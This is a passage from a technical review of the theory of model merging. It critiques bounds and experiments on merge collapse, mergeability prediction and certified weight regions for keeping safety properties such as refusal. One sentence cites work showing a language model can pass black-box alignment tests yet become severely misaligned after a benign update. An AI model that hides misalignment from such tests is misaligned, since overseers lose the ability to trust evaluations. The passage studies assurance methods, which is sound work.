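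Even if the learning rates agreed, the bound would probably be vacuous. When all sources train for K steps, one part of ε equals 5Nβ²ζ²(K − 1), where ζ² is the largest of the ζᵢ². With N = 8, K = 1,000, β = 1 and ζ² = 0.01, this part is about 400, while a model that guesses uniformly among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. This part also grows with K, although Li and colleagues say ε shrinks with longer training.

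### Does the stability bound predict trends?

Li and colleagues tested the bound's qualitative predictions by fine-tuning thousands of models on 20 image classification tasks. They changed one training setting at a time and merged the resulting models. For three sizes of ResNet, they averaged each result over 15 random groups of tasks. For vision transformers, they used eight tasks and several merging methods, including TIES and DARE, which drops random entries of each task vector and rescales the rest.

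Merged models improved when the sources had more training data or larger batches, and got worse with more sources or a higher learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, every merged ResNet-18 collapsed. The theorem's learning rate is at least 0.04, so using it would presumably have ruined these merges.

Not all of these results are strong evidence for the theory. Longer training helped some networks and hurt others, and Li and colleagues count both outcomes as confirmation because, under the theory, the best number of steps can differ between networks. Almost any theory of learning predicts that more data helps. The learning rate is a better test, since the instability term is proportional to η² and so rises a hundredfold between 0.001 and 0.01, but the term can be tiny at both rates. With 1,000 steps, 10,000 examples, batches of 64, β = σ² = 1 and ζ² = 0.01, it rises from 0.000005 to 0.0005,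 far too little to explain a collapse. Larger steps also move the sources farther from the base and from one another, and the smoothness bounds covered earlier would predict trouble from that alone.

Li and colleagues also claim to prove that TIES and DARE lower the excess error by removing conflicting or small entries from the task vectors. They treat the spread of the task vectors as ζᵢ², but ζᵢ² describes the tasks' losses, which don't change when a task vector is edited. Trimming doesn't always reduce the spread either. For example, if two sources change a weight by 0.1 and 0.3, each change is 0.1 from their mean. Trimming only the smaller change makes the values 0 and 0.3, each 0.15 from the mean. They also infer a lower error from a lower upper bound, the same mistake as in the theorem about many-shot merging.

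The bound therefore cannot certify a given merge, and is useful mainly as advice to people who train models for merging to keep the learning rate low and use plenty of data.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and the model drawn at random

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") add noise to the weights, which avoids the need to count models. They compare a distribution Q over weight vectors, such as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a distribution P fixed before the data is seen, such as a Gaussian centred on the base model. The farther Q is from P, the more the training data influenced the result, and the larger the possible gap between training and test error.

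Dalili and Mahdavi (2025), in *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, apply this idea to merging. For a single source and a loss between 0 and 1, with one free constant set to 1, their bound is

true loss ≤ 2 · [ training loss + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ] + s²G

Both losses are averages over models drawn from Q. The variance of the noise is s², and G is the average squared gradient, which measures how steep the loss is around the model. The KL divergence compares distributions over weights, not over outputs. If the noise has the same variance for every weight, the divergence equals the squared length of the task vector divided by 2s².

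Suppose the task vector has length 0.5, s = 0.01, n = 10,000 and the training loss is 0.02. The KL divergence is then 1,250, and the first part of the bound is 0.29. The calculation assumes the training loss stays at 0.02 under the noise, but in a model with 100 million weights, noise of 0.01 per weight moves the weight vector by about 100, or 200 times the length of the task vector. Limiting the noise to a total length of 0.5 requires s = 0.00005, which raises the KL divergence to 50 million and makes the bound vacuous. Noise adapted to each weight could give a better bound, but suitable noise levels would have to be found.

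Dalili and Mahdavi's first theorem combines such bounds for several sources. It concerns a model drawn at random: pick source j with probability wⱼ, add noise, and use the result. With aᵢ as the importance of task i in the evaluation and Lᵢ as the true loss on task i,

loss of the random model ≤ Σ wⱼ · (bound for source j on its own task) + Σ Σ aᵢwⱼ · [ Lᵢ(source j) − Lⱼ(source j) ]

The last sum, called cross-task heterogeneity, measures how much worse each source does on the other sources' tasks. Suppose two specialists each have a 5% error rate on their own task and 60% on the other's. If they are weighted equally, the heterogeneity term is 27.5 points, so the bound cannot be lower than 32.5%. That is the expected error from choosing a specialist by coin toss, but it cannot be used to predict the error from averaging their weights. The earlier refusal example shows how large the difference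 between the two methods can be.

### Linearization as an assumption

To get from the random model to the average, Dalili and Mahdavi linearize the network. They replace its output f with a straight-line approximation around the base model:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, a network's outputs are approximately linear in its weights. If the approximation were exact, averaging the source models' weights would be the same as averaging their outputs. The merged model would then behave like an ensemble of the sources, and with a convex loss function, its loss could not exceed their average loss.

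Fine-tuning can easily move a model out of the region where the linear approximation works. The two-weight refusal model with base weights (0.1, 0.1) refuses 50% of the time. Fine-tuning it to (2, 2) raises the refusal rate to 98%, but the linearized model predicts only 60%. Dalili and Mahdavi list the linearization assumption as a limitation and call the behaviour far from this regime uncertain.

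Their second theorem has the form

Lₐ(M) ≤ R + [ Lₐ(M) − L_w(M) ] + D

Here M is the average of the sources with weights wⱼ. R collects the sources' own bounds, and D depends on their distances from M and on how steep the loss is at M. Lₐ and L_w are the merged model's true losses, with the tasks weighted by importance and by merging weight. The loss that the theorem is supposed to limit, Lₐ(M), appears on both sides. Cancelling it leaves

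L_w(M) ≤ R + D

If the merging weights match the tasks' importance, as when a plain average is judged equally on every task, the two losses are identical and the bound applies to both. Otherwise, the bound may not hold for the loss of interest. Suppose the merging weights are 0.9 and 0.1, both tasks matter equally, and R + D = 0.1. A merged model with a loss of 0 on the first task and 1 on the second would satisfy the bound, since L_w would be 0.1, but its average loss over the two tasks would be 0.5.

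The assumptions also conflict. The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the network's output and always lies between 0 and 1. But a linearized network with Gaussian noise on its weights can output any real number, and a convex function that stays between 0 and 1 on the whole real line must be constant. As stated, the theorem therefore covers only losses that don't depend on the output. Restricting the weights to a bounded region might fix this but would require a new proof.

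### From KL divergence to error rate

Dalili and Mahdavi's third theorem needs no linearization and makes no assumption about how anyone trained or merged the models. Write pₜ for the output probabilities of source t, q for those of the merged model and yₜ for the true probabilities of the labels. If the merged model always gives its most likely answer, then

average error rate ≤ √( 2 · average KL(pₜ‖q) ) + √( 2 · average KL(yₜ‖pₜ) )

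Both averages run over tasks and their inputs. The first term comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions using the square root of their KL divergence. The second accounts for the sources' mistakes. The proof assumes that each input determines its label. If the labels were fair coin tosses and both models predicted 50%, the right-hand side would be zero but the error rate would be 50%. When labels are uncertain, the theorem holds only for error above the unavoidable minimum.

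The square root makes the bound weak. A divergence of 0.02 between the source and merged models gives √0.04 = 0.2, so the bound allows a 20% error rate even if the source makes no errors. Reducing this term to one percentage point requires a divergence of at most 0.00005. If a model samples its answers from its probabilities, as language models often do, Pinsker's inequality gives a somewhat better result. The average probability of any behaviour, such as refusing, differs between the two models by at most √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points for a divergence of 0.02.

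The second term is often larger. A source that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every input makes no mistakes, but its KL divergence from the true labels is 0.11, which adds 46 points to the bound.

These theorems motivate a merging method, SAMerging, which works as follows:

1. Give each source a separate scaling factor for every layer of the network.
2. Run the sources and the merged model on a small set of unlabelled inputs from each task.
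3. Adjust the factors to reduce the KL divergence from each source to the merged model on that source's task.
4. Prefer factors for which the divergence also stays low after small changes. This technique is called sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM.

On eight image tasks with the small CLIP model ViT-B/32, SAMerging reached 87.1% average accuracy using 1,600 unlabelled images per task, and 83.8% using 16. The separate models scored 90.3%, a single model trained on all the tasks scored 88.5%, and plain averaging scored 66.3%. On seven language tasks with GPT-2, the merged model scored 74.9% and the separate models scored 82.0%.

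The theorem guarantees far less than this. The separate image models are wrong on 9.7% of inputs. When a model's top answer is wrong, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least 0.69. The models' average divergence from the labels is therefore at least 0.067, which makes the second term alone at least 37 points. Even for a merge that reproduced every model perfectly, the theorem could guarantee at most 63% accuracy, which is less than plain averaging achieved in the test.

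The layer-by-layer factors also fall outside the second theorem, which covers only one weight per source, with weights that sum to 1. In an ablation, the full method scored 85.2% and a version with neither the KL objective nor SAM scored 83.5%, which suggests that the theory's practical contribution is modest.

The third theorem is more practical than the stability bound because a user can estimate the KL divergence for a particular merge from the models' outputs, without knowing how the source models were trained. But the estimate needs fresh inputs, since SAMerging tunes its factors to make the divergence small on the inputs it used for tuning.

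### Task arithmetic in a simplified transformer

Another approach avoids linearization by studying a network simple enough to analyse exactly. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind the stability bound) does this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Every task is a yes-or-no question about a set of tokens. Some tokens carry either a pattern specific to the task or the opposite pattern, and the more common of the two determines the answer.

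The merged model is θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂, and the guarantees depend on the correlation r between the two tasks' patterns. The tasks are aligned if r is positive, irrelevant to each other if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative.

- Adding works for aligned or irrelevant tasks if λ ≥ 1 − r + c, where c is a small constant. With r = 0.5, λ has to be slightly above 0.5, and with r = 0 it has to be slightly above 1.
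- Subtracting removes the second task and keeps the first if the tasks are irrelevant and λ ≤ 0. For contradictory tasks, λ has to lie in a negative range whose ends scale with 1/r² and 1/r, up to unspecified constants.

The first condition can be read as requiring a total strength of slightly more than 1 for the second task, with λ coming from its own task vector and r from the other one. When the tasks are contradictory, each vector weakens the other task, so the theorem gives no value of λ for adding them.

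Li and colleagues illustrate this with coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell odd from even and the colour gives a hint. They varied how the colours related to the answer in two datasets and tried values of λ from −1 to 2. These are the test accuracies at the best value:

| Tasks | Goal | Best λ | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Keep both | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
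| Aligned | Keep both | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Contradictory | Keep both | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant | Remove the second | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | Remove the second | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | Remove the second | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

The pattern fits the theory. But 5% accuracy on questions with two possible answers doesn't mean the model has forgotten the task, because reversing its answers would give 95% accuracy.

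They also prove that a combination of task vectors from mutually irrelevant tasks can solve a new task if at least one of the old tasks is related to it. In a test on a new digit task, coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6 gave 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the better of the two sources and 92.2% for a model fine-tuned on the new task. Finding those coefficients required a search that scored each candidate on the new task.

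These guarantees hold for a nonlinear network, but using them requires knowing r, which in the simplified model is the correlation between two known patterns. No such pattern defines "solves mathematics problems" or "refuses harmful requests" in a large language model. If one source model learned to comply with every request and another learned to refuse harmful ones, their tasks would presumably count as contradictory, and adding has no guarantee in that case.

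The conditions for adding two sources also don't overlap with those of the stability bound, which requires coefficients that add up to 1. In the simplified transformer, the guarantee for adding requires one coefficient of 1 and another of at least 1 − r + c. Since r cannot exceed 1, these always add up to more than 1.

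## How many models can be merged before performance fails?

The results so far give conditions under which a merge should work. A merge that violates them may still succeed, so they don't set a limit on how many models can be merged. Researchers have looked for a limit in theory and in experiments but haven't found a number that holds generally. The experiments suggest that the choice of models matters more than how many there are.

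Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 merges of two to eight language models. The seven that scored far below their base model each combined only two models. Merging a mathematics model with a coding model lowered the average score over six benchmarks from 68.0, for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, to 49.5. A merge of eight models scored 68.0, against 68.1 for its base. However, the merging method favours large merges because it averages the K task vectors and then multiplies the result by 1/K. Each of eight models therefore contributes 1/64 of its change, while each of two contributes 1/4. This kept the eight-model merge close to its base, so its score doesn't show that it retained the source models' specialised abilities.

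### Tasks that fail under every method

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, compare each merged model with the specialists instead. They use "merging collapse" for a catastrophic loss of a specialist's performance on its own task. They fine-tuned eight base models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and merged the eight specialists from each base using five methods. Plain averaging lost between 14% and 29% of the specialists' performance on average, depending on the base. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how unevenly the losses fell (accuracy in per cent):

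| Task | Specialist | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 94.4 |
| RTE (entailment) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 47.7 | 85.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| WNLI (pronoun reference) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 43.7 | 21.1 |

The identical QQP scores suggest that all five merged models gave the same answer to nearly every question. WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. A score of 20% means the merged model often reversed the answers or failed to give a valid one.

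Cao and colleagues also merged adapters for Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group limited every task's loss to 10%. In one group, a single task lost 71% to 79% under all three methods tested. Replacing that task with tasks that looked more compatible cut the group's worst loss under TIES from 71% to 18% in one trial and 19% in another.

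Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the merging method. Their statistical test found very strong differences between tasks and no significant difference between methods. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that the methods are equivalent, and on Llama-3.1-8B, DARE lost 66% on average, compared with 22% for plain averaging.

### The enclosing-ball limit

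To explain collapse, Cao and colleagues look at hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes between input and output. They define the distance between two models as the root mean square difference between their hidden states on the same inputs. Δ is the largest distance between any two sources. The error of a merge is its mean squared distance from the source that it matches worst. With d as the number of entries in a hidden state, their theorem bounds the smallest achievable error:

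Δ²/4 ≤ smallest error ≤ Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

The lower bound follows from the triangle inequality. If two sources are Δ apart, no model can be closer than Δ/2 to both, whichever method produced it. The upper bound comes from the smallest ball that encloses all the sources. The ball's centre is a weighted average of the sources, and Jung's theorem (1901) limits its radius.

Suppose Δ = 2. With two sources, the midpoint is at distance 1 from each, so the squared error is 1. Three sources at distance 2 from one another form a triangle whose centre has a squared error of 1.33. With eight sources, all still at distance 2 from one another, the squared error is 1.75, and it approaches 2 as the number of sources and the dimension grow. Adding sources without increasing Δ can therefore at most double the smallest squared error, and the theorem gives no number of models at which merging must fail.

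Cao and colleagues claim that sources are mergeable within an error budget if and only if the upper bound is within the budget. The "only if" part is wrong. With two sources, Δ = 2, a budget of 1.5 and a large d, the upper bound is almost 2, so their test rejects the merge even though the midpoint has an error of only 1. At best, the theorem shows that a budget of 2 is enough and a budget below 1 can't be met. Between 1 and 2, whether the sources can be merged depends on how they are arranged.

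Even the "if" part needs a stronger assumption than the paper states. Cao and colleagues assume linear mode connectivity, meaning that every weighted average of the sources has a low loss. The proof treats averaging the weights as equivalent to averaging the hidden states, but this does not follow from the assumption. In the earlier two-weight refusal example, ab was 4 in both sources but 0 in their average. If ab is instead the value of a hidden unit that the training tasks never use, both sources and their average can still have a low loss. Δ is zero, so the theorem guarantees an error of zero, but the average has an error of 16. If the loss is low on all the tasks, the assumption also rules out the collapse that the theorem is supposed to explain.

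The proof also picks a different centre for each input, but a merge uses the same coefficients for every input. Joining each model's hidden states for all inputs into one long vector, and replacing d with the number of source models minus one, fixes this step. For a large language model, the ceiling of Δ²/2 still holds after this change.

The theorem limits changes in hidden states, not losses in accuracy, so experiments have to test whether Δ predicts collapse. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B specialists. Hidden-state distance was significantly related to the loss from merging for every method except DARE, with p-values of 0.001 to 0.006. With 28 pairs, those p-values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, which account for about a quarter to a third of the variation. The p-values overstate the evidence because the pairs reuse the same eight models.

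### Does each extra model add less?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, offer a geometric reason why the gains from merging level off. They take the merge of all available models and consider every weight vector whose loss is at most ε higher. If the loss is quadratic, these vectors fill an ellipsoid, which is long in directions where the loss curves gently and short where it curves sharply. Gaussian width measures how far such a set extends, on average, in random directions. For M models, the paper gives

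width ≈ √( 2ε · (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_M) )

where the λᵢ are curvatures of the loss in different directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that each further model adds less width than the one before, because the square root grows ever more slowly.

When the curvatures are equal, each model adds less width than the last. With 2ε = 1 and every λᵢ = 1, the widths for one to four models are 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, but the width still grows without limit. Wang and colleagues say that later models add directions of lower curvature, in which case each model can add more width than the last. With curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the widths are 1, 3.3 and 10.5. The derivation also gives no reason why each model should correspond to exactly one direction of curvature.

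The paper then derives a threshold for k, the number of non-zero parameters, which it expects to grow with the number of models:

k ≤ D − Σ rᵢ² / (distance² + rᵢ²)

D is the total number of parameters, the rᵢ are the radii of the ellipsoid, and the distance is between the current merge and the merge of all models. According to the paper, performance must decline once the number of models, k, exceeds the threshold, but k can never exceed it. Each of the D − k terms in the sum is at most 1, so the sum is at most D − k and the threshold is at least k. For example, if D = 10, k = 6 and each of the four terms is 0.5, the threshold is 8.

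Gains levelled off in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who merged up to ten adapters for Gemma-2-2B using methods that search for good combinations on validation data. With one of these methods, accuracy on commonsense questions was 64.5% for two adapters, 70.4% for four, 71.1% for six and 69.9% for ten. The differences beyond four are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the small drop at ten does not indicate a collapse.

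### What an average can reach

*Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weighted average lies in the convex hull of its sources if its coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. The hull is a line segment for two sources and a triangle for three. For eight sources, it has at most seven dimensions, in a space with billions. If two sources raised a weight by 0.2 and 0.4, but the best model for both tasks would raise it by 0.6, no such average can produce that model. Task arithmetic with a larger λ and methods that search with random noise can produce models outside the hull, but these aren't necessarily better.

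For a fixed set of tasks, adding a model can't make the best possible weighted average worse, because the new model can be given a weight of zero. If performance on those tasks falls as a developer adds models, the cause is a poor choice of averaging weights. This reasoning doesn't apply when each new model brings a new task, as in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, because the merged model then has to perform well on more tasks.

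### Predicting failure before merging

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tested how well 28 measurements of a pair of models, including comparisons of their task vectors, activations and loss gradients, predict the success of a merge. They fine-tuned two CLIP image models separately on each of 20 tasks. For each CLIP model, they merged all 190 pairs of fine-tuned versions by five methods. They then fitted a weighted sum of the measurements to predict each merged model's accuracy relative to the two fine-tuned models it came from, and tested the predictions on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

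The correlation between predicted and actual success ranged from 0.45, for task arithmetic on one model, to 0.70, for plain averaging on the other. Even the best prediction therefore accounts for only about half of the variation. The predictions only rank pairs and don't estimate how accurate a merge will be.

The properties that predicted a successful merge differed between methods. For plain averaging, similar activations and overlap between the main directions of the task vectors were among the strongest predictors, while for TIES and task arithmetic the distance between the task vectors mattered more. A large distance between the two models' gradients predicted worse merges for every method. Zhou and colleagues call low gradient distance and a few similar conditions "necessary but not sufficient" for a good merge. Correlations of this size cannot establish that a condition is necessary,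 because some pairs that violate it may still merge well.

In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) instead treat mergeability as a property of a single update. They trained a separate adapter for each of 824 factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly, and 639 of the adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each successful adapter repeatedly with random others and recorded how often the corrected answer survived. Answers survived more often when the base model had already given them a probability close to that of its wrong answer. The size of the weight change barely predicted survival (correlation 0.10). Merging therefore seems most likely to lose corrections that were furthest from the base model's existing knowledge.

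Rahamim and colleagues found that the most robust adapters kept their answers whichever adapters they were merged with, and concluded that mergeability is mainly intrinsic. But the researchers had selected those adapters for surviving every earlier merge, so the test was likely to favour that conclusion. The distribution of scores also changed with the merging algorithm, which better fits Zhou and colleagues' view that the method and the partner both matter.

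Longer training can improve a specialist model but make it harder to merge. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, argue that overtraining harms merging, and Crisostomi found that merging fully trained models worked no better than merging models trained for a single pass over the data. Lee and colleagues trained one model on Japanese text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. Training on another billion tokens at five times the learning rate improved both in their own domains, but the merged model then scored 35.8, compared with 56.1 for the base model.

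Lee and colleagues had predicted this collapse from the weights alone. Their score is

c · √(V / K)

where K is the number of sources, c is the factor that multiplies the averaged task vector, and V is the variance of the task vectors' entries across the sources, averaged over weights. If two sources change a weight by 0.8 and −0.2, for example, the variance at that weight is 0.25. Computing these statistics takes about two minutes of processor time for a model with 7 billion parameters. A score above 0.0019 flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones.

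This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found no significant link between merging loss and four measures of conflict between weights. But those measures are all ratios or angles, so they ignore the absolute size of the weight changes. In tests by Lee and colleagues, size alone separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as variance did, while measures of sign conflict tended to be higher in the harmless merges. The two groups also define failure differently, one as performing worse than the specialist models and the other as performing worse than the base model.

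The important figure for assurance is how often a merge that passes the screen still fails. Lee and colleagues fixed their threshold and then predicted 14 further outcomes, 12 of them correctly. Eleven of the 14 merges passed the screen, and the two errors were passing merges that collapsed. Even if those 11 were a random sample of merges, the Clopper–Pearson bound would only put the failure rate below 47% with 95% confidence.

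One of the two missed merges combined a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version. Both models differed from the base model by nearly the same large change, so their variance was low, but applying half of that change lowered the score from 68.1 to 39.3. The screen measures disagreement between the source models, so it cannot detect damage they have in common. Lee and colleagues add that the screen doesn't measure safety behaviour, and that merged models need separate safety tests before deployment.

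## Can a whole region of weights be certified in advance?

Mergeability screens are run on one merge at a time. A region of weights is certified once someone proves that every weight vector in it meets a specification. Anyone can then accept a new model by checking that its weights lie in the region. Testing a finished model cannot replace this proof if the model will change again. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a language model can pass standard black-box alignment tests and become severely misaligned after one benign update.

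Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define safety for an update mechanism M, which takes the trained weights θ and a new dataset D′ and returns a change in the weights. With φ as the score for bad behaviour and δ as the tolerance, as before, M is δ-safe if

for every D′: E[ φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y) ] ≤ δ

The average is taken over data from the original task, so the definition doesn't constrain the model's performance on the new task. A locally invariant domain is the certified region T described earlier, with the added conditions that it is connected and contains θ. Any mechanism whose results are always in T is therefore δ-safe. A precursor, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), defines a stricter "maximal safe set of weights", for which the output must be acceptable on every input in a given range, not just on average.

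### A box worked by hand

Take a model with weights (3, 1) that multiplies each weight by the corresponding input and adds the results. On the input (1, 2), its output is 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose the specification is that this output must stay positive. If each weight may move by up to r in either direction, the lowest output occurs when both weights fall by r:

(3 − r) · 1 + (1 − r) · 2 = 5 − 3r

This is positive if r is below 5/3. The certified region is then a box in which the first weight is strictly between 1.33 and 4.67 and the second is strictly between −0.67 and 2.67.

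A second model has weights (6, 0). The midpoint of the two models is (4.5, 0.5), which lies in the box, so the certificate covers it before anyone runs it. Its output is 5.5. The second model lies outside the box because its first weight, 6, is more than 4.67. The check is conservative, so it fails to certify this model even though its output of 6 is acceptable.

A different box, with the first weight running from 1 to 6 and the second from 0 to 2, would have included both models. The lowest output in that box is 1. But choosing it requires knowing roughly where the second model lies.

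### Bounding the outputs of a whole network

With several layers, the uncertain weights of one layer multiply signals that are also uncertain. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) handles this with interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every signal through the network. The smallest and largest possible products each come from one of the four combinations of end points. If a weight is between −1 and 2 and a signal is between 1 and 3, the combinations give −1, −3, 2 and 6, so the product is between −3 and 6. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster formula based on midpoints and widths. It gives −4 to 6 here, which is still correct but wider. Their whole calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

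For a classifier, the last step compares the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible score for each of the others. If the right class's score is still higher, every model in the box classifies that example correctly.

Bounding related signals separately adds slack, as in the earlier x − x example, and the slack can grow with every layer. Suppose a layer computes 2h − h from two copies of a signal h that lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The true result is h, but interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 and an upper limit of 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. The uncertainty has tripled from ±0.1 to ±0.3. After ten such layers it would be about ±5,900, although the real signal would still lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

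A zonotope avoids this particular error by representing the signal as h = 1 + 0.1e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and using the same e for both copies. Then 2h − h is exactly 1 + 0.1e. Zonotopes can also describe the region of weights. In the hand-worked example, the weights (3, 1) + e · (3, −1) give an output of 5 + e, which is at least 4, so the whole line segment is safe, including the second model at e = 1. The smallest box around this segment contains the corner (0, 0), where the output is 0, so no box can certify the whole segment. Since a task vector is a direction in weight space, slanted regions look well suited to merging. The framework of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allows zonotopes, but they work out and test only boxes.

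Exact answers are probably infeasible to compute for large networks. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether every network in a box of weights is safe is ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU networks. That makes it as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations has no real solution. When the weights are fixed and only the input varies, the corresponding problem is co-NP-complete, and existing exact verifiers can tackle it with linear constraints. Uncertain weights multiply uncertain signals, which makes the constraints polynomial. The problem remains just as hard for a single known input, and even if the boxes narrow as the network grows.

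Wurm's proof relies on a network that uses some weights more than once, as convolutional layers do. The case where every weight is used only once remains open. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so some networks may be easy to certify. But it explains why practical methods use bounds that are sound but loose.

### Finding a useful region

To search for the largest box that meets the specification, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a primal-dual method, which puts a price on violating the constraint:

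1. Take a box around the trained weights and compute the upper bound on φ for a batch of examples.
2. Adjust the sides of the box to increase its size minus price × (bound − δ).
3. Raise the price if the bound exceeds δ, and lower it otherwise.
4. Repeat, saving the box at intervals.
5. Compute a final certificate for each saved box.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so its gradient can't guide the search. The method therefore searches using the average probability of the right answer and uses accuracy only for the final certificate.

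The largest box is often not the best. In one run, the boxes were still growing after 1,000 steps, but those that left the most room to learn a second task appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search enlarges the box by widening the intervals of weights that barely affect the output, while the weights that matter most stay almost fixed. For example, if a weight's input is always zero, widening its interval makes the box larger but no more useful. They therefore keep several boxes and choose among them later.

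To make an update safe, the method projects it onto a box, replacing each weight outside its interval with the nearest endpoint. If the box in the hand-worked example allows each weight to move by up to 1.6, projection turns (6, 0) into (4.6, 0), whose output is 4.6.

The certificate so far covers only the examples used to compute it. To extend it to new data from the same source, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues lower the tolerance δ by √( ln(1/β) / (2N) ), where N is the number of examples and β the permitted failure probability. This is the same margin as in the earlier bound for a model fixed in advance. With δ = 0.05, β = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the margin is 0.039, so at most 11 of the 1,000 examples may fail anywhere in the box. With fewer than 600 examples, the margin exceeds the tolerance and no box can pass. At these settings, the Clopper–Pearson bound would need only 59 examples if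 none of them failed.

As with that bound, the examples used for the certificate must not have been used to choose what is certified. The algorithm published by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues uses the same dataset for training and for the box search, so a user needs a separate, unused dataset for the certificate. Certifying several boxes and then picking one also requires a larger margin. With 1,000 examples, the margin rises from 0.039 for one box to 0.051 for ten, which exceeds the tolerance.

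### From updates to merges

These definitions concern updates, but they also apply to merges because they don't depend on how the new weights were produced. If each source has a certified region for its own property, a merge in the intersection of these regions has all the properties. A merge outside the intersection can be projected onto it if the intersection is not empty.

Suppose source A is the model (3, 1) with its box of half-width 1.6. Source B is the model (6, 0), whose output on the input (1, −1) is 6 and must also stay positive. A half-width of 2.9 is safe for B because the lowest output in that box is 6 − 5.8 = 0.2.

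| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| A's box | 1.4 to 4.6 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| B's box | 3.1 to 8.9 | −2.9 to 2.9 |
| Intersection | 3.1 to 4.6 | −0.6 to 2.6 |

The midpoint (4.5, 0.5) is in the intersection, so it keeps both properties. The sum of the two models, (9, 1), is outside the intersection, and projection moves it to (4.6, 1), which gives outputs of 6.6 on A's input and 3.6 on B's.

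The intersection of boxes is easy to compute, but it is empty if the intervals fail to overlap at even one weight. In a model with a billion weights, intervals that overlap at 99.9999% of the weights still fail to overlap at a thousand. The failure probabilities also add up. If eight sources each have a certificate with β = 0.05, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong may be as high as 40%.

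If the base model already has the required property, certifying a region around it avoids the intersection. Suppose a publisher certifies a box around an aligned model, and everyone who fine-tunes it stays inside. The plain average of their models is then also inside, because each averaged weight lies between the sources' values. The same holds for Fisher merging with diagonal matrices. It also holds for TIES with λ = 1 if the box contains the base, since TIES either averages some of the sources' changes at each weight or keeps the base value. The merged model in the earlier TIES example is farther from the base than either source, but any box that contains both sources also contains it. Task arithmetic can leave the box when λ exceeds 1/n, because it can push a weight beyond every source's value.

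All of this is deduction, and no published experiment appears to have tested certified regions on merges. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) computes certificates for merges, but they are statistical bounds on a merged model's error, not proofs about a region of weights.

The closest experiment is older and uses regions that nobody proved safe. In *Model Aggregation via Good-Enough Model Spaces*, Guha and Smith (2018) let each source find a ball of weights within which its accuracy stays above a threshold. They estimate the radius by testing random points on the ball's surface, which can miss directions where accuracy falls below the threshold. A central server then looks for a point that lies in every ball.

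Guha and Smith split the data among five sources by class, so each source saw only two digits on MNIST. For simple linear classifiers, they set accuracy thresholds of 40% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, and they report that higher thresholds left no intersection. The merged models scored 45.6% and 21.0%, slightly above the thresholds. Plain averages scored 44.4% and 15.4%, and models trained on all the data scored 92.6% and 59.7%.

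For neural networks, they matched individual hidden units and kept every unmatched unit, which made the merged network larger than its sources. On MNIST it scored 43.9%, against 25.9% for the plain average. Training the last layer further on 1,000 shared images raised this to 88.6%, but such training can move the weights outside the regions.

Developers who control the training can compute another kind of region. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a box that contains every weight vector training could reach if someone altered the data within stated limits. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) runs test inputs through such a box to find the highest and lowest loss of any model in it. If every source model came with a box, averaging the boxes' end points would give a box for the merged model. But the calculation has to follow the training run step by step, so nobody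 can do it for a downloaded model.

### InterContiNet

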